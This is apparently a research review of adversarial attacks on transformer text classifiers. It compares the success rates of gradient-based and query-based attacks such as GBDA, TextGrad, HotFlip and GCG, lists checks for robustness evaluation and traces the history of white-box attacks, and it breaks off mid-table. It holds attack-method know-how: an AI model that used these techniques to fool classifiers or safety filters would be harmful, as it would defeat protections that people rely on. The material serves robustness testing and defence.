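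| Attack | Standard | FreeLB | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8 | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| BAE | 86.6 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| BBA | 86.0 | 83.6 | 91.7 |
| HotFlip | 56.1 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| GBDA | 85.7 | 67.4 | 27.7 |
| TextGrad | 93.5 | 92.2 | 92.0 |

The ASCC classifier classified 87.94% of sentences correctly before any attack. A developer who tested it only with GBDA would have measured about 64% accuracy under attack and might have concluded that the training worked. TextGrad reduced accuracy to 7%. BBA, which uses no gradients, also succeeded on 91.7% of the sentences, so the classifier was easy to fool and GBDA's search had failed.

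GBDA had similar trouble on RTE, where it succeeded against the ASCC classifier on 34.7% of pairs, compared with 67.5% for TextGrad and 55.9% for BERT-Attack. This may be because GBDA searches with blended embeddings, and ASCC trains the classifier to give the right label on embeddings that no text can produce. If the classifier resists the blends but not real token swaps, gradients computed on the blends would be poor at identifying swaps that fool it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because another form of embedding training, PGD-AT, hardly affected GBDA on SST-2.

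HotFlip fails in the same way on larger models. It succeeded on 56.1% of SST-2 sentences against BERT but on only 23.3% against RoBERTa and 18.4% against ALBERT, while TextGrad fooled RoBERTa on 96.5% and ALBERT on 93.5%. HotFlip also did worse than texts that TextFooler had prepared on BERT, which changed the labels of RoBERTa and ALBERT about 38% of the time without using either model's gradients or scores. When a white-box attack does worse than texts prepared on another model, its success rate doesn't measure the victim's robustness.

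A high success rate can also be misleading. On RTE, GBDA's success rate was about two points higher than TextGrad's against two of the specially trained classifiers, but its texts had perplexities of 986 and 1,331, compared with about 220 and 205 for TextGrad's. GBDA changed the labels mainly with text that no one would write, so its higher success rate is not evidence that it is the better attack.

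### Checks before reporting a result

The following checks can catch most of these problems. They matter most when the result is good news for the classifier.

1. **Run more steps.** If success is still rising when the search stops, the result depends on the number of steps. TextGrad's success rate increased with the number of steps on all five tasks. Hou and colleagues say that five steps were enough to beat the best query-based attack on every dataset, but this conflicts with their own result for AG News, where BBA was still slightly ahead after 20.
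2. **Restart the search.** A different random start can lead to a different set of edits. Restarts clearly helped TextGrad, which used fewer than two on average. Other attacks that use random choices should get the same number of restarts. An attack with no random choices gains nothing from them, so its developers could allow it more candidates or queries instead.
3. **Use a query-based attack as a floor.** At least one such attack should run on the same texts with the same limits. An input should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. On the ASCC classifier, TextGrad and BBA together must therefore have fooled at least 92.0% of the sentences, and possibly nearly all of them. Hou and colleagues suggest combining attacks in this way but did not test it.
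4. **Compare with random edits.** This matters for attacks that try many texts, since some may fool the classifier by luck. For GBDA, one control would be to draw 100 texts from the starting scores, before any optimisation.
5. **Classify the final text again.** The label that counts is the one the victim gives after re-tokenization. Any edit limit or similarity threshold should also apply to the re-tokenized text.
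6. **Have people check the label.** People who have not seen the original label should classify a random sample of the successful texts. In Hou and colleagues' label check on SST-2, 43.5% of TextGrad's texts kept the original sentiment, against 39.75% of BAE's texts for the same 100 sentences. If these shares held for all their successes, the rates of valid success would be about 41% and 34%, instead of 93.5% and 86.6%.

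The last check changes the estimate of the classifier's robustness much more than it changes the comparison between the two attacks. TextGrad still leads by about six points, but it no longer appears that almost every sentence has a valid adversarial version. The sample is too small to determine the exact rates.

### Larger and newer classifiers

Larger BERT-style models have not been much harder to attack with word replacements. BERT-Attack changed the label of about 87% of IMDB reviews for both standard BERT and BERT-Large, which has about three times as many weights. On Yelp, its success rate was 95% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. These results agree with TextGrad's high success rates against RoBERTa and ALBERT.

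*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) contains the widest test of model size. It covers classifiers fine-tuned from two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. The six tasks included classifying IMDB reviews, detecting spam and deciding which of two words is longer.

Howe and colleagues used a white-box attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), that adds ten tokens to the end of the text. In each round, it uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist changes to these tokens, then keeps the change with the best actual loss. The original text stays intact. On two tasks, the design guaranteed that the correct label would not change, and on the others, Howe and colleagues checked samples by hand to confirm that it had not.

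Larger models were only sometimes more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded on almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. For Qwen2.5, larger models were more robust on IMDB but not on spam detection. Howe and colleagues chose a different attack strength for each task to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%, so we cannot use the rates to tell which task is easiest to attack.

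The attack's success rate rose smoothly as it used more computation. A single success rate therefore applies only to one amount of computation, and a classifier that withstands a short attack may fail under a longer one. Each step requires running the model, so the same number of steps takes more computation on a larger model. Cutting the number of steps to save money could make the larger model look more robust than it is.

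Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers on texts altered by GCG. On several tasks, five rounds of this training reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The larger models kept most of this protection when the attack put its tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. Testing a classifier trained this way with the tokens in a new position is therefore a useful addition to the checks above.

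These success rates are not comparable with those for TextGrad or GBDA, which replace words in the original text and try to keep it fluent. A classifier could ignore a meaningless suffix and still be fooled by a synonym, or the reverse. Howe and colleagues' results support the view that gradients can help against classifiers with billions of weights. They describe the query-based attack BEAST as weaker than GCG, even though BEAST could add 25 tokens and GCG only ten. But BEAST had to draw its tokens from a language model to keep the suffix fluent, a restriction GCG did not have.

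Recent evidence on word-replacement attacks comes mostly from query-based ones. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler and BAE on five transformers fine-tuned to classify sentiment in Bangla. BAE had a success rate of 54.2%, and both attacks were stronger than attacks that paraphrased or back-translated whole sentences. MuRIL, a model trained on many Indian languages, was more robust than the models trained specifically for Bangla. The test differs from the English ones in its language, labels and similarity measures, so BAE's lower success rate is not evidence that these classifiers are more robust than BERT. The study included no white-box attack to compare with BAE.

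Word replacements did much worse against systems that combine several models. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested fact-checking systems that search for evidence before deciding whether a claim is true. Against the systems built on large language models, texts from attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack succeeded at most 3.90% of the time. Language models that rewrote whole claims, using up to ten label-only queries, succeeded 20% to 40% of the time. But the fact-checkers did not reveal probabilities, so the word-replacement attacks had to prepare their texts on other models, and Bethany and colleagues call the comparison "structurally asymmetric". The low rates show that such texts transferred poorly to these systems, but they don't measure how well an attack using the systems'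 own gradients would do.

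## How many white-box attacks there were before 2021

The papers on GBDA and the block-sparse attack both claim that little similar work existed. These claims differ in scope, and some are easier to defend than others.

### What the papers claim

In their April 2021 preprint, Guo and colleagues call GBDA "the first general-purpose gradient-based attack against transformer models". They don't define "general-purpose", but they describe the method as potentially applicable to any model that makes predictions from text. They write that earlier attacks "mostly" query the victim model as a black box, so they don't rule out earlier attacks that used gradients. They mention universal triggers separately and set them aside because people notice them easily. Their account of earlier work describes HotFlip and TextBugger as attacks that edit characters, without mentioning that both can use gradients.

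Sadrizadeh and colleagues make two broader claims in their March 2022 paper: that "only a few white-box attacks" exist against language-processing models of any kind, and that GBDA is "the only white-box attack in the literature against transformer models". They qualify the second claim twice with "to our knowledge", but repeat it in their conclusion without the qualification.

The second claim was wrong when they made it. VL-Attack, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues posted in the same month as GBDA, uses gradients to attack BERT. The paper also describes white-box attacks on text as an established line of work, with earlier examples that changed characters, words and phrases.

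Other papers from the period disagree about whether white-box or black-box attacks were more common. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, says that white-box attacks were difficult to adapt to text, so much research had gone into black-box ones. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) says that most robustness studies had used black-box methods. But *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) says that "most existing attack strategies" rely on gradients. That sentence appears under the heading "White-box attacks", so it may mean only that most white-box attacks use gradients.

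### What to count

This section counts a paper if it appeared by the end of 2020, produced real text that fooled a model, and used gradients computed through that same model. Each paper counts once, however many variants it tested.

This rule leaves out adversarial training that only perturbs embeddings, since it produces no text. It also leaves out *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, which computes gradients on a copy of the target system. It includes attacks on translation and text generation, because the claim by Sadrizadeh and colleagues covers all transformer models, not only classifiers. It also includes attacks that add or write whole passages, although Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, found that the vast majority of attacks change individual tokens.

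Several other papers qualify. In 2017, Liang and colleagues used the size of the gradient to find the phrases that mattered most to a classifier, then inserted, misspelled or removed phrases by hand. The same year, Samanta and Mehta used the gradient to decide which words to remove or replace first. Ebrahimi and colleagues extended HotFlip to translation in 2018. Xu and colleagues' comparison included TYC, an attack by Tsai and colleagues that moves embeddings along the gradient, finds the nearest words, and swaps them in one at a time.

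Three more white-box attacks targeted transformers. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019) used a translation model's gradients to choose replacement words, then trained the model on the altered sentences to make it more robust. T3 (2020) encoded a text as vectors with an autoencoder, adjusted the vectors using the target model's gradients, and decoded the result into words. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) searched for texts that were unrelated to a given text but that a BERT-based model treated as similar to it.

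| Year | Attack | Victim models | Task | What the gradient chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues | LSTM | sentiment | tokens |
| 2017 | Liang and colleagues | convolutional | topic | positions and phrases |
| 2017 | Samanta and Mehta | convolutional | sentiment and other classification | positions |
| 2017 | HotFlip | character-based LSTM, convolutional | topic, sentiment | positions and tokens |
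| 2018 | Gong and colleagues | convolutional | sentiment, topic | positions and tokens |
| 2018 | Seq2Sick | LSTM, **one transformer** | summarization, translation | positions and tokens |
| 2018 | Sato and colleagues | LSTM | sentiment, topic, grammar errors | tokens |
| 2018 | Ebrahimi and colleagues, translation | character-based LSTM | translation | positions and tokens |
| 2018 | TextBugger, white-box version | logistic regression, convolutional, LSTM | sentiment | positions |
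| 2019 | TYC | LSTM and convolutional in the test by Xu and colleagues | sentiment | tokens |
| 2019 | Cheng, Jiang and Macherey | **transformer** | translation | tokens |
| 2019 | Universal triggers | LSTM and attention models, **GPT-2** | sentiment, entailment, text generation | tokens |
| 2020 | T3 | **BERT**, LSTM with attention and others | sentiment, question answering | tokens |
| 2020 | *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* | **BERT** and related models | paraphrase detection, retrieval and others | tokens |

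The table lists 14 papers but is probably incomplete. It omits *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018), a borderline case, because its greedy half blanks out words and measures the output probability, which needs no gradient. None of the models it attacked was a transformer, so including it would not affect the claims about transformers.

### Gradient attacks on transformers

Five of the 14 papers used gradients computed through a transformer, so GBDA was not the first gradient-based attack on one. But most of the five did not test the robustness of a fine-tuned classifier. Seq2Sick and the paper by Cheng, Jiang and Macherey attacked translation models. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-2's gradients to make it write racist text, while the classifiers they attacked were older designs. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* includes an attack on a paraphrase detector, which classifies whether two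 texts mean the same thing, but the attack writes an unrelated text instead of making small changes to an existing one.

T3 is the closest precedent for GBDA. It attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with access to the model's weights, and was meant to leave the correct label unchanged. It is therefore also false that no one had used gradients to attack a transformer text classifier before 2021, although T3 is the only clear counterexample in the table.

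Older attacks could also have run on transformers. HotFlip's estimate needs only token embeddings and a gradient, which every transformer provides. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues adapted the word-level version to BERT in 2021, it worked well. The table shows their results and the figures they copied from an earlier paper for two query-based attacks, all as adversarial accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Yelp | IMDB | SNLI | MNLI |
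|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 9.2 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 5.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| TextFooler | 6.6 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 17.5 |

HotFlip reduced accuracy further than either query-based attack on three of the four datasets. On IMDB it did so while editing 2.7% of the tokens, compared with 4.4% for BERT-Attack and 6.1% for TextFooler. HotFlip may not be the stronger method, because the classifiers may not have been identical and it did much worse in the later benchmark by Hou and colleagues. But these results show that a gradient-based attack from 2017 could fool BERT on most inputs under some rules. Such results were therefore rare before 2021 partly because few experiments had been run, not only because methods were lacking. The September 2021 version of the paper on *OpenAttack* (2020), a software toolkit, supports this further by running several older gradient-based attacks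 on BERT.

### Access to the weights without gradients

An attack can use a model's internals without computing a gradient. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT classifiers for sentiment and entailment, and a transformer for translation. None of their methods uses gradients, so the paper does not count as an early gradient-based attack on transformers.

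The attacks replace one word in each sentence. The greedy version blanks out each word in turn and picks the one whose removal changes the output probability most. It then tries random replacements until the label changes or it has tried the whole vocabulary. A second version also tries to keep the sentence's vector close to the original. The attention-based version instead picks the word with the highest or lowest attention score. Reading those scores requires access to the model's internals, so this version is a white-box attack in the broad sense.

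The table gives success rates on 100 sentences or pairs that the victim models had classified correctly. The attention figure is the best result among the four attention-based variants.

| Attack | Sentiment, LSTM | Sentiment, BERT | Entailment, LSTM | Entailment, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 0.8% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Best attention-based | 62% | 17% | 78% | 54% |
| Greedy | 79% | 52% | 95% | 75% |
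| Greedy, similar sentence vector | 78% | 50% | 95% | 75% |

Attacks guided by attention scores from BERT's first layer succeeded on only 17% of sentiment reviews, and scores from its last layer led to success on less than 10%. Blanking out words and observing the output worked three times as often as using the first-layer scores. Extra access to a model therefore helps only if the attack uses it well, and judging white-box attacks by this experiment would have meant underestimating them.

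Hsieh and colleagues conclude that BERT is more robust than an LSTM. Their results support this for single-word replacements chosen without gradients. In their translation test, an attack that could change up to three words to make a chosen keyword appear in the output also succeeded less often against a transformer (10.5% of sentences) than against an LSTM (27.5%). But a weak search can also produce low success rates. The 50% success rate against BERT on sentiment is far below what later gradient-based attacks achieved on Yelp reviews, although those attacks could change more words.

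Many of the successes may not be valid either. Crowd workers chose the original label 68.8% of the time when they read reviews that the greedy attack with the similarity rule had altered to fool BERT, and 64.6% of the time for the plain greedy attack. One of the plain attack's replacements turned a phrase about a restaurant into "never a nice treat", which changes the sentiment as well as the classifier's answer.

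This paper would be the table's sixth attack on transformers if the counting rule accepted any use of a model's internal values. Sadrizadeh and colleagues define white-box attacks by what the attacker can access, "the parameters and gradients of the system", rather than by how the attack uses it. Under that definition, their claim about GBDA is less accurate than a count of gradient methods suggests.

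### Counts in toolkits and comparisons

Toolkits and comparisons from the period roughly show what share of all attacks used gradients, because each collected attacks that its developers considered important. A count of papers doesn't show this share.

| Source | Attacks listed | White-box or usable with gradients | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TextAttack* | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| *OpenAttack*, September 2021 version | 15 | 4 | 27% |
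| *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, character-level attacks | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The lowest share comes from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library of that name. Only one of the library's 16 attacks, HotFlip, uses gradients. The library also includes Seq2Sick and TextBugger, but in versions that don't use gradients, and it labels both "black-box". Counting attacks by their original designs would raise the number of gradient-based attacks from one to three, or 19%.

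*OpenAttack* classifies TextBugger differently, listing it as one of four gradient-based attacks but noting that it can also run on scores alone. The other three are HotFlip, universal triggers, and the method of Papernot and colleagues. All four predate 2021, although this version of the paper appeared after GBDA. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) also lists TextBugger as both white-box and black-box. There are so few white-box attacks that reclassifying one method can change their share by several percentage points.

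Five of the six attacks in the comparison by Xu and colleagues are white-box, which seems to contradict the others. Three of the five come from the withdrawn paper by Gong and colleagues and differ mainly in how they compute the step in embedding space. The six attacks therefore come from three white-box papers and one black-box paper. Xu and colleagues also chose the attacks to test methods of evaluation, so the share of white-box attacks is not an estimate for the whole field. In their experiments, none of the five ran directly on a transformer.

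The publication dates are more informative than any of these shares. Of the 14 papers in the table of gradient-based attacks, nine appeared between 2016 and 2018 and five in 2019 or 2020. *TextAttack* shows the opposite trend for gradient-free attacks. Nine of its attacks, including TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack, come from papers that introduced gradient-free methods, which it dates to 2019 or 2020. It contains no gradient-based attack from those two years. White-box methods were thus a substantial part of early research on text attacks and became rarer just as BERT became a common target.

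The library's users would also have had little reason to prefer the gradient-based option. Morris and colleagues tested five attacks on an LSTM sentiment classifier that had 77.3% accuracy. HotFlip, which is gradient-based, reduced this only to 64.6%, the smallest drop of the five, while TextFooler, which is query-based, reduced it to 2.2%. The search method does not explain the whole difference, because the library restricts HotFlip's replacements much as the original paper did, and TextFooler had its own rules. Still, anyone who ran both with their default settings would have seen HotFlip fail on most of the texts where TextFooler succeeded.

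### Which claims hold up

It is fair to say that there were few white-box attacks before 2021. Fourteen papers in five years is a small number for a field in which a single toolkit could include 16 attacks, and several of the 14 are variations on the same idea. Some used the gradient only to find important words and chose the replacements in another way. The word "few" fits best for 2019 and 2020.

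T3 used gradients to attack a BERT sentiment classifier in 2020, so the claim that there were no such attacks on transformers before 2021 is false, even under a strict definition. The claim that GBDA was still the only one in March 2022 is even weaker, since VL-Attack had been public for almost a year. Sadrizadeh and colleagues qualified their statement with "to our knowledge", which makes it an honest mistake, but later papers should not repeat it as fact.

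Whether GBDA was the first "general-purpose" attack depends on what the term means. If it means that the method can run on any transformer classifier, HotFlip qualifies and is more than three years older. HotFlip is arguably more general, because GBDA also needs a language model with the victim model's vocabulary. GBDA has a stronger claim if the term means that the attack was tested on a range of models, because Guo and colleagues ran it on three kinds of transformer and three kinds of classification task.

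Some attacks before GBDA also aimed for fluent text. T3's decoder is designed to produce grammatical sentences, and one version of *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* uses a language model to make its texts read naturally. GBDA added a search that adjusts every position at once, using a gradient that also accounts for fluency and similarity to the original text. None of the earlier attacks in the table combines all of these features for a transformer classifier.

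The preprint's claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. GBDA appears to be the first gradient-based attack on several transformer classifiers that optimised fluency and similarity together with the classifier's error.

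## Why white-box attacks were few

Any explanation has to account for both the low number of white-box attacks before 2021 and the decline in new ones after 2018. A constant difficulty can explain the low number but not the decline.

### Text is discrete

The reason researchers give most directly is that gradient-based optimisation does not extend readily to text. Sadrizadeh and colleagues make this point and conclude that "therefore" only a few white-box attacks exist. Guo and colleagues say that some researchers turned to black-box word replacement to get around the problem. Hou and colleagues add that the best place to edit and the best replacement depend on each other, which makes the search harder.

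The same view was common in 2018. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) wrote that it is impossible to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input words. They introduced the query-based GeneticAttack, which keeps 60 altered versions of a text, combines the more successful ones and edits the results, for up to 20 rounds.

The claim of impossibility is too strong. HotFlip had already computed a gradient for the one-hot input in December 2017, and Gumbel-softmax, which lets gradients pass through a choice of token, dates from November 2016. Alzantot and colleagues learned of HotFlip while preparing their paper and treated it as parallel work. Their other objection to gradient methods was that replacing many words with their neighbours in embedding space produces odd sentences. To avoid this, they took at most eight close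 synonyms for a word, kept the four that a language model rated most likely in context, and tested those on the victim model. A gradient-based search could have used the same filter.

The weaker claim that gradient attacks were possible but seemed to work badly is easier to defend. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) published an experiment in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that could have discouraged others. Their attack, DeepWordBug, queries the victim model to find important words and then misspells them. For comparison, they applied the same misspellings to the words with the largest gradients and to randomly chosen words. With up to 30 character edits, the best query-based ranking reduced an LSTM's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value across eight datasets, compared with 16% for the gradient ranking and 7% for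 random choice.

The 16% average is probably too low. On AG News, the gradient version reduced accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative fall of 46%, but the results table lists it as 10%. If the accuracies are right, the average is 21%, still far below the query-based rankings.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the gradient is probably a poor measure of a word's importance. But they used only its size, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a tiny movement in the most harmful direction. A misspelling instead moves the word's vector to one fixed point, because the LSTM gives every word outside its dictionary the same "unknown" vector. Suppose the gradient at one word is (4, 0) and the move to the unknown vector is (0.1, 2), while at another word the gradient is (1, 1) and the move is (2, 1). Gradient size ranks the first word higher. HotFlip estimates the rise in loss as the dot product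 of the gradient and the move, which is 0.4 for the first word and 3 for the second. It therefore ranks the second word higher, which is correct if the loss is roughly linear. The experiment tested a poor use of the gradient, but a reader in 2018 would still have seen an attack with full access to the model do much worse than one that only queried it.

These difficulties don't explain the decline, since text was just as discrete in 2017 as in 2020. They also aren't specific to transformers. Word pieces make synonym lists harder to use, but a transformer provides a gradient for each embedding just as an LSTM does.

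### No measure of a small change

Pixel distances have gradients, so the loss in an image attack can include the size of the change to the image. Gao et al. wrote in January 2018 that no metric existed for the difference between two texts, and they limited the number of character edits instead. Guo et al. and Sadrizadeh et al. both describe measuring this difference as a difficulty separate from discreteness. Hou et al. make a similar point about fluency.

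The difficulty matters most for an attack like GBDA, which can put any token in any position. Without penalties, it could easily fill a text with unrelated tokens. The dates of its main components may explain why it did not appear sooner.

| Date | Ingredient | Use in GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Adam | updates the scores |
| 2016 | Margin loss | rewards a wrong label |
| 2016 | Gumbel-softmax | provides gradients for token choices |
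| 2018 | BERT | victim model |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | victim model and fluency penalty |
| 2019 | BERTScore | similarity penalty |
| 2021 | GBDA | combines them |

GBDA appeared within about two years of GPT-2 and BERTScore, which fits the idea that this kind of attack could not be built until suitable measures existed. This is an inference, because Guo and colleagues do not say that the attack was impossible earlier.

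The fluency penalty also needed a language model with the victim's tokenizer, because both models take the same blends of tokens as input. Suppose the first three entries in the victim's vocabulary are "good", "bad" and "film", while the language model's are "the", "good" and "of". A blend with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would then be mostly "good" in the victim's input but mostly "the" in the language model's, so the penalty would measure the fluency of a different text.

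Reordering the entries would fix this example but not the general problem, because some tokens exist in only one of the vocabularies. The tokenizers may also split a word into different numbers of pieces, so the positions no longer match. The language model's tokenizer can retokenize a finished text, but not a blend of tokens, because a blend contains no words.

Older classifiers often had their own vocabularies, so an attacker would have had to train a language model for each one. That was inconvenient but possible, as Guo and colleagues later showed by training one for BERT.

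A filter avoids this problem because it is applied only to finished text and needs no gradient. Alzantot and colleagues used an existing Google language model as a filter in April 2018, a year before GPT-2 was available. The TextAttack library of Morris and colleagues offers both GPT-2 and BERTScore as filters that accept or reject a text. A gradient-based search can also use these filters if it produces real tokens during the search.

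The block-sparse attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues is further evidence that the new measures were not essential. Its loss contains only the victim's error and a penalty on the number of changed positions, which Seq2Sick had already used in 2018. The attack rejects dissimilar texts using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which also dates from 2018. Everything the method needs, apart from the GPT-2 victim, existed before 2019. The lack of a differentiable measure of meaning can therefore explain why GBDA came late, but not why white-box attacks in general were few.

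### Query-based attacks already worked

Hou and colleagues call query-based attacks the mainstream in language processing. If those attacks already fooled most classifiers, researchers had less reason to develop more complicated white-box attacks. No one gives this as the reason white-box attacks were few, but results from the period make it plausible. Alzantot and colleagues changed an LSTM's prediction on 97% of IMDB reviews by altering 14.7% of the words on average. In 2019, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on three kinds of classifier and reported the following adversarial accuracies in per cent.

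| Victim | Film-review sentences | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 15.9 |
| LSTM | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 16.4 |
| BERT | 11.5 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 19.3 |

On four of the five datasets, a gradient-based attack could have beaten TextFooler's success rate against the older classifiers by only a few points. BERT left more room for improvement on every dataset. The success of query-based attacks therefore explains the lack of interest in white-box attacks on older models better than it explains the scarcity of such attacks on transformers.

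Guo and colleagues argued for gradients by noting that BERT-Attack left BERT with 10.6% accuracy on AG News, whereas image attacks can reduce accuracy to zero on almost all tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a text attack has to preserve meaning, and some texts may have no valid adversarial version. But a query-based attack alone cannot show whether the model is robust on the remaining 10.6% of texts or the search missed adversarial versions of them, so anyone who wanted a worst-case measure still had a reason to try gradients.

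Query-based attacks could also be slow. GeneticAttack took an average of 43.5 seconds for each successful sentiment example on reviews cut to 100 words. When Morris and colleagues ran attacks on IMDB, some of the slowest, including GeneticAttack and SememePSO, took more than four days for 1,000 reviews, or almost six minutes each. TextFooler was usually faster, but it needed an average of 4,403 queries to attack BERT on news articles of 885 words.

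Xu and colleagues compared how long HotFlip and TextFooler took to reduce the accuracy of sentiment classifiers to a similar level. HotFlip took 0.06 to 0.6 seconds per text, depending on the dataset, and TextFooler took 0.5 to 8.0. They also compared the attacks when each could change only one word. On short film reviews, HotFlip reduced the accuracy of an LSTM with attention from 78.8% to 30.1%, while TextFooler reduced it to 49.9%. Each attack did better on one of the two sets of Yelp reviews. Using gradients clearly saved time, but these results don't show that HotFlip is the better attack, because TextFooler had stricter rules about meaning.

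Query-based attacks took less programming. A model works with TextAttack if it accepts a list of strings and returns scores, whatever software it runs on. A gradient-based attack also needs the model's embedding table, its tokenizer and a way to backpropagate to the input. Someone testing several models would have to connect each one to the attack separately.

Toolkits can explain only part of this preference. TextAttack appeared in 2020, too late to influence the papers of 2018 and 2019. AllenNLP Interpret, an earlier library for explaining predictions, already included gradient-based word swaps. The TextAttack paper includes a one-line command for adversarially training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on AG News with HotFlip. Morris and colleagues report no results from that command, but it let users run a gradient-based attack on a transformer classifier in 2020 without writing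 any code.

### Real attackers seldom have the weights

Papers on query-based attacks often state this motive. In January 2018, Gao and colleagues called black-box attacks "more realistic scenarios". Their example was Perspective, Google's service for detecting toxic comments, which anyone can query but whose weights are not public. *TextBugger*, posted that December, reported attacks on text services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. On IMDB reviews, the attacks had a 100% success rate against the Microsoft and Amazon services. In July 2019, Jin and colleagues described an attacker without access to the model's architecture or parameters as "a common case".

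Gao and colleagues also argued that researchers had neglected black-box attacks on text in favour of white-box ones. The later claim that white-box attacks were rare is the reverse, but both may have been true when they were made. Researchers who wanted to fill a gap in 2018 would have chosen a query-based attack, and if enough of them did, white-box attacks would have become the neglected kind by 2021.

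*FastWordBug* (February 2020) repeated the complaint about neglect in almost the same words, although TextFooler and GeneticAttack were already public, so the complaint is weak evidence about the state of the field in 2020. The six white-box papers that *FastWordBug* lists are more informative. They all date from 2016 to 2018, which fits the decline in the count of papers.

By the end of 2020, some researchers were designing attacks that needed even less access to the victim model. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* describes an attack that uses only the victim's top label, with no substitute model or training data. Its abstract presents success in this "highly restricted setting" as part of the achievement. If reviewers and readers also valued attacks that needed less access, a white-box attack would have looked like a step backwards.

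Realism was not the main motive for every query-based attack. Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm to avoid the limitations of gradient methods, and described being able to use it without access to the weights as "an added benefit". Not every query-based paper is therefore evidence for the realism explanation.

The realism argument against white-box testing has clear weaknesses. Jin and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Alzantot and colleagues all trained the classifiers in their main experiments themselves, so they had the weights but chose not to use them. A developer testing a classifier before release also has the weights. Morris and colleagues say the ultimate goal of studying attacks is to improve models, which is a reason to use whatever access makes the test stronger.

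Outside attackers can benefit from gradients too. TextAttack came with 82 pre-trained models, whose weights anyone could download. *TextBugger* showed that texts prepared on offline models could fool commercial services, so an attacker could compute gradients on a local classifier even when the target was hidden. GBDA's transfer attack later used this approach with only the target's labels.

The argument's weaknesses do not make it any less likely to be a reason why white-box attacks were few. Researchers said they preferred realistic access and designed their attacks accordingly. It is uncertain how many of them would otherwise have worked on gradient-based attacks.

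Jin and colleagues may have had a further reason not to study white-box attacks, since they call finding the important words "trivial" when gradients are available. This is compatible with Sadrizadeh and colleagues' view that white-box attacks are hard, because choosing a good replacement is harder than ranking words with gradients. If many researchers thought mainly about the ranking, they may have considered white-box attacks too easy to be worth a paper.

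### BERT was new

BERT appeared in October 2018, a little over two years before 2021. In July 2019, Jin and colleagues wrote that "almost no work" had attacked it on text classification. They didn't distinguish between gradient-based and query-based attacks, so both kinds were rare at that point.

A low total is unsurprising in so short a time. For each new attack on BERT, researchers had to fine-tune victim models, run experiments and write a paper, and several of the measures used to judge the results were also new. Five papers in the earlier table used a transformer's gradients: one from 2018, two from 2019 and two from 2020. But query-based work progressed faster, so the short time does not fully explain the low total.

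By the end of 2020, however, researchers had tested at least four query-based attacks on BERT classifiers: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and SememePSO. In the earlier count, only T3 and *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* used BERT's gradients to produce adversarial text. Researchers had the same two years for both kinds of attack, so lack of time can explain why there were few attacks on BERT of any kind, but not why most of them didn't use gradients. Nor does it apply to attacks on older networks.

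### Gradients went into training instead

Some researchers used gradients to perturb embeddings during training, which doesn't require converting the perturbed embeddings back into words. This work may have drawn effort away from attacks. None of the sources gives this as a cause, so the explanation is based only on the dates and on what the methods could do.

Speed mattered more in training than in testing. At 43.5 seconds per review, running GeneticAttack once on all 25,000 IMDB training reviews would take almost 13 days on one graphics processor. Alzantot and colleagues added only 1,000 adversarial examples to their training set and found no improvement in robustness. Hou and colleagues say that query-based attacks are hard to combine with gradient-based training. Perturbing embeddings was much faster and avoided the problem of discrete text, so it was an easy application for researchers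 who wanted to use gradients.

There is little evidence of a large shift. Hou and colleagues cite four papers that trained on perturbed embeddings in this way, only two of which predate 2021. They cite six that generated adversarial texts in advance and added them to the training data. Training and attacking can also support each other, as when Sato and colleagues used the same perturbations for both. Showing that training displaced attacks would require evidence that researchers stopped working on attacks to pursue training.

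### Which shortage each explanation fits

The table separates the shortage of white-box attacks on text models in general from the shortage of such attacks on transformers. It also shows which causes the authors themselves state.

| Explanation | Basis | Any text model | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is discrete | stated as a cause | low total, but not the decline | no additional effect, apart from word pieces |
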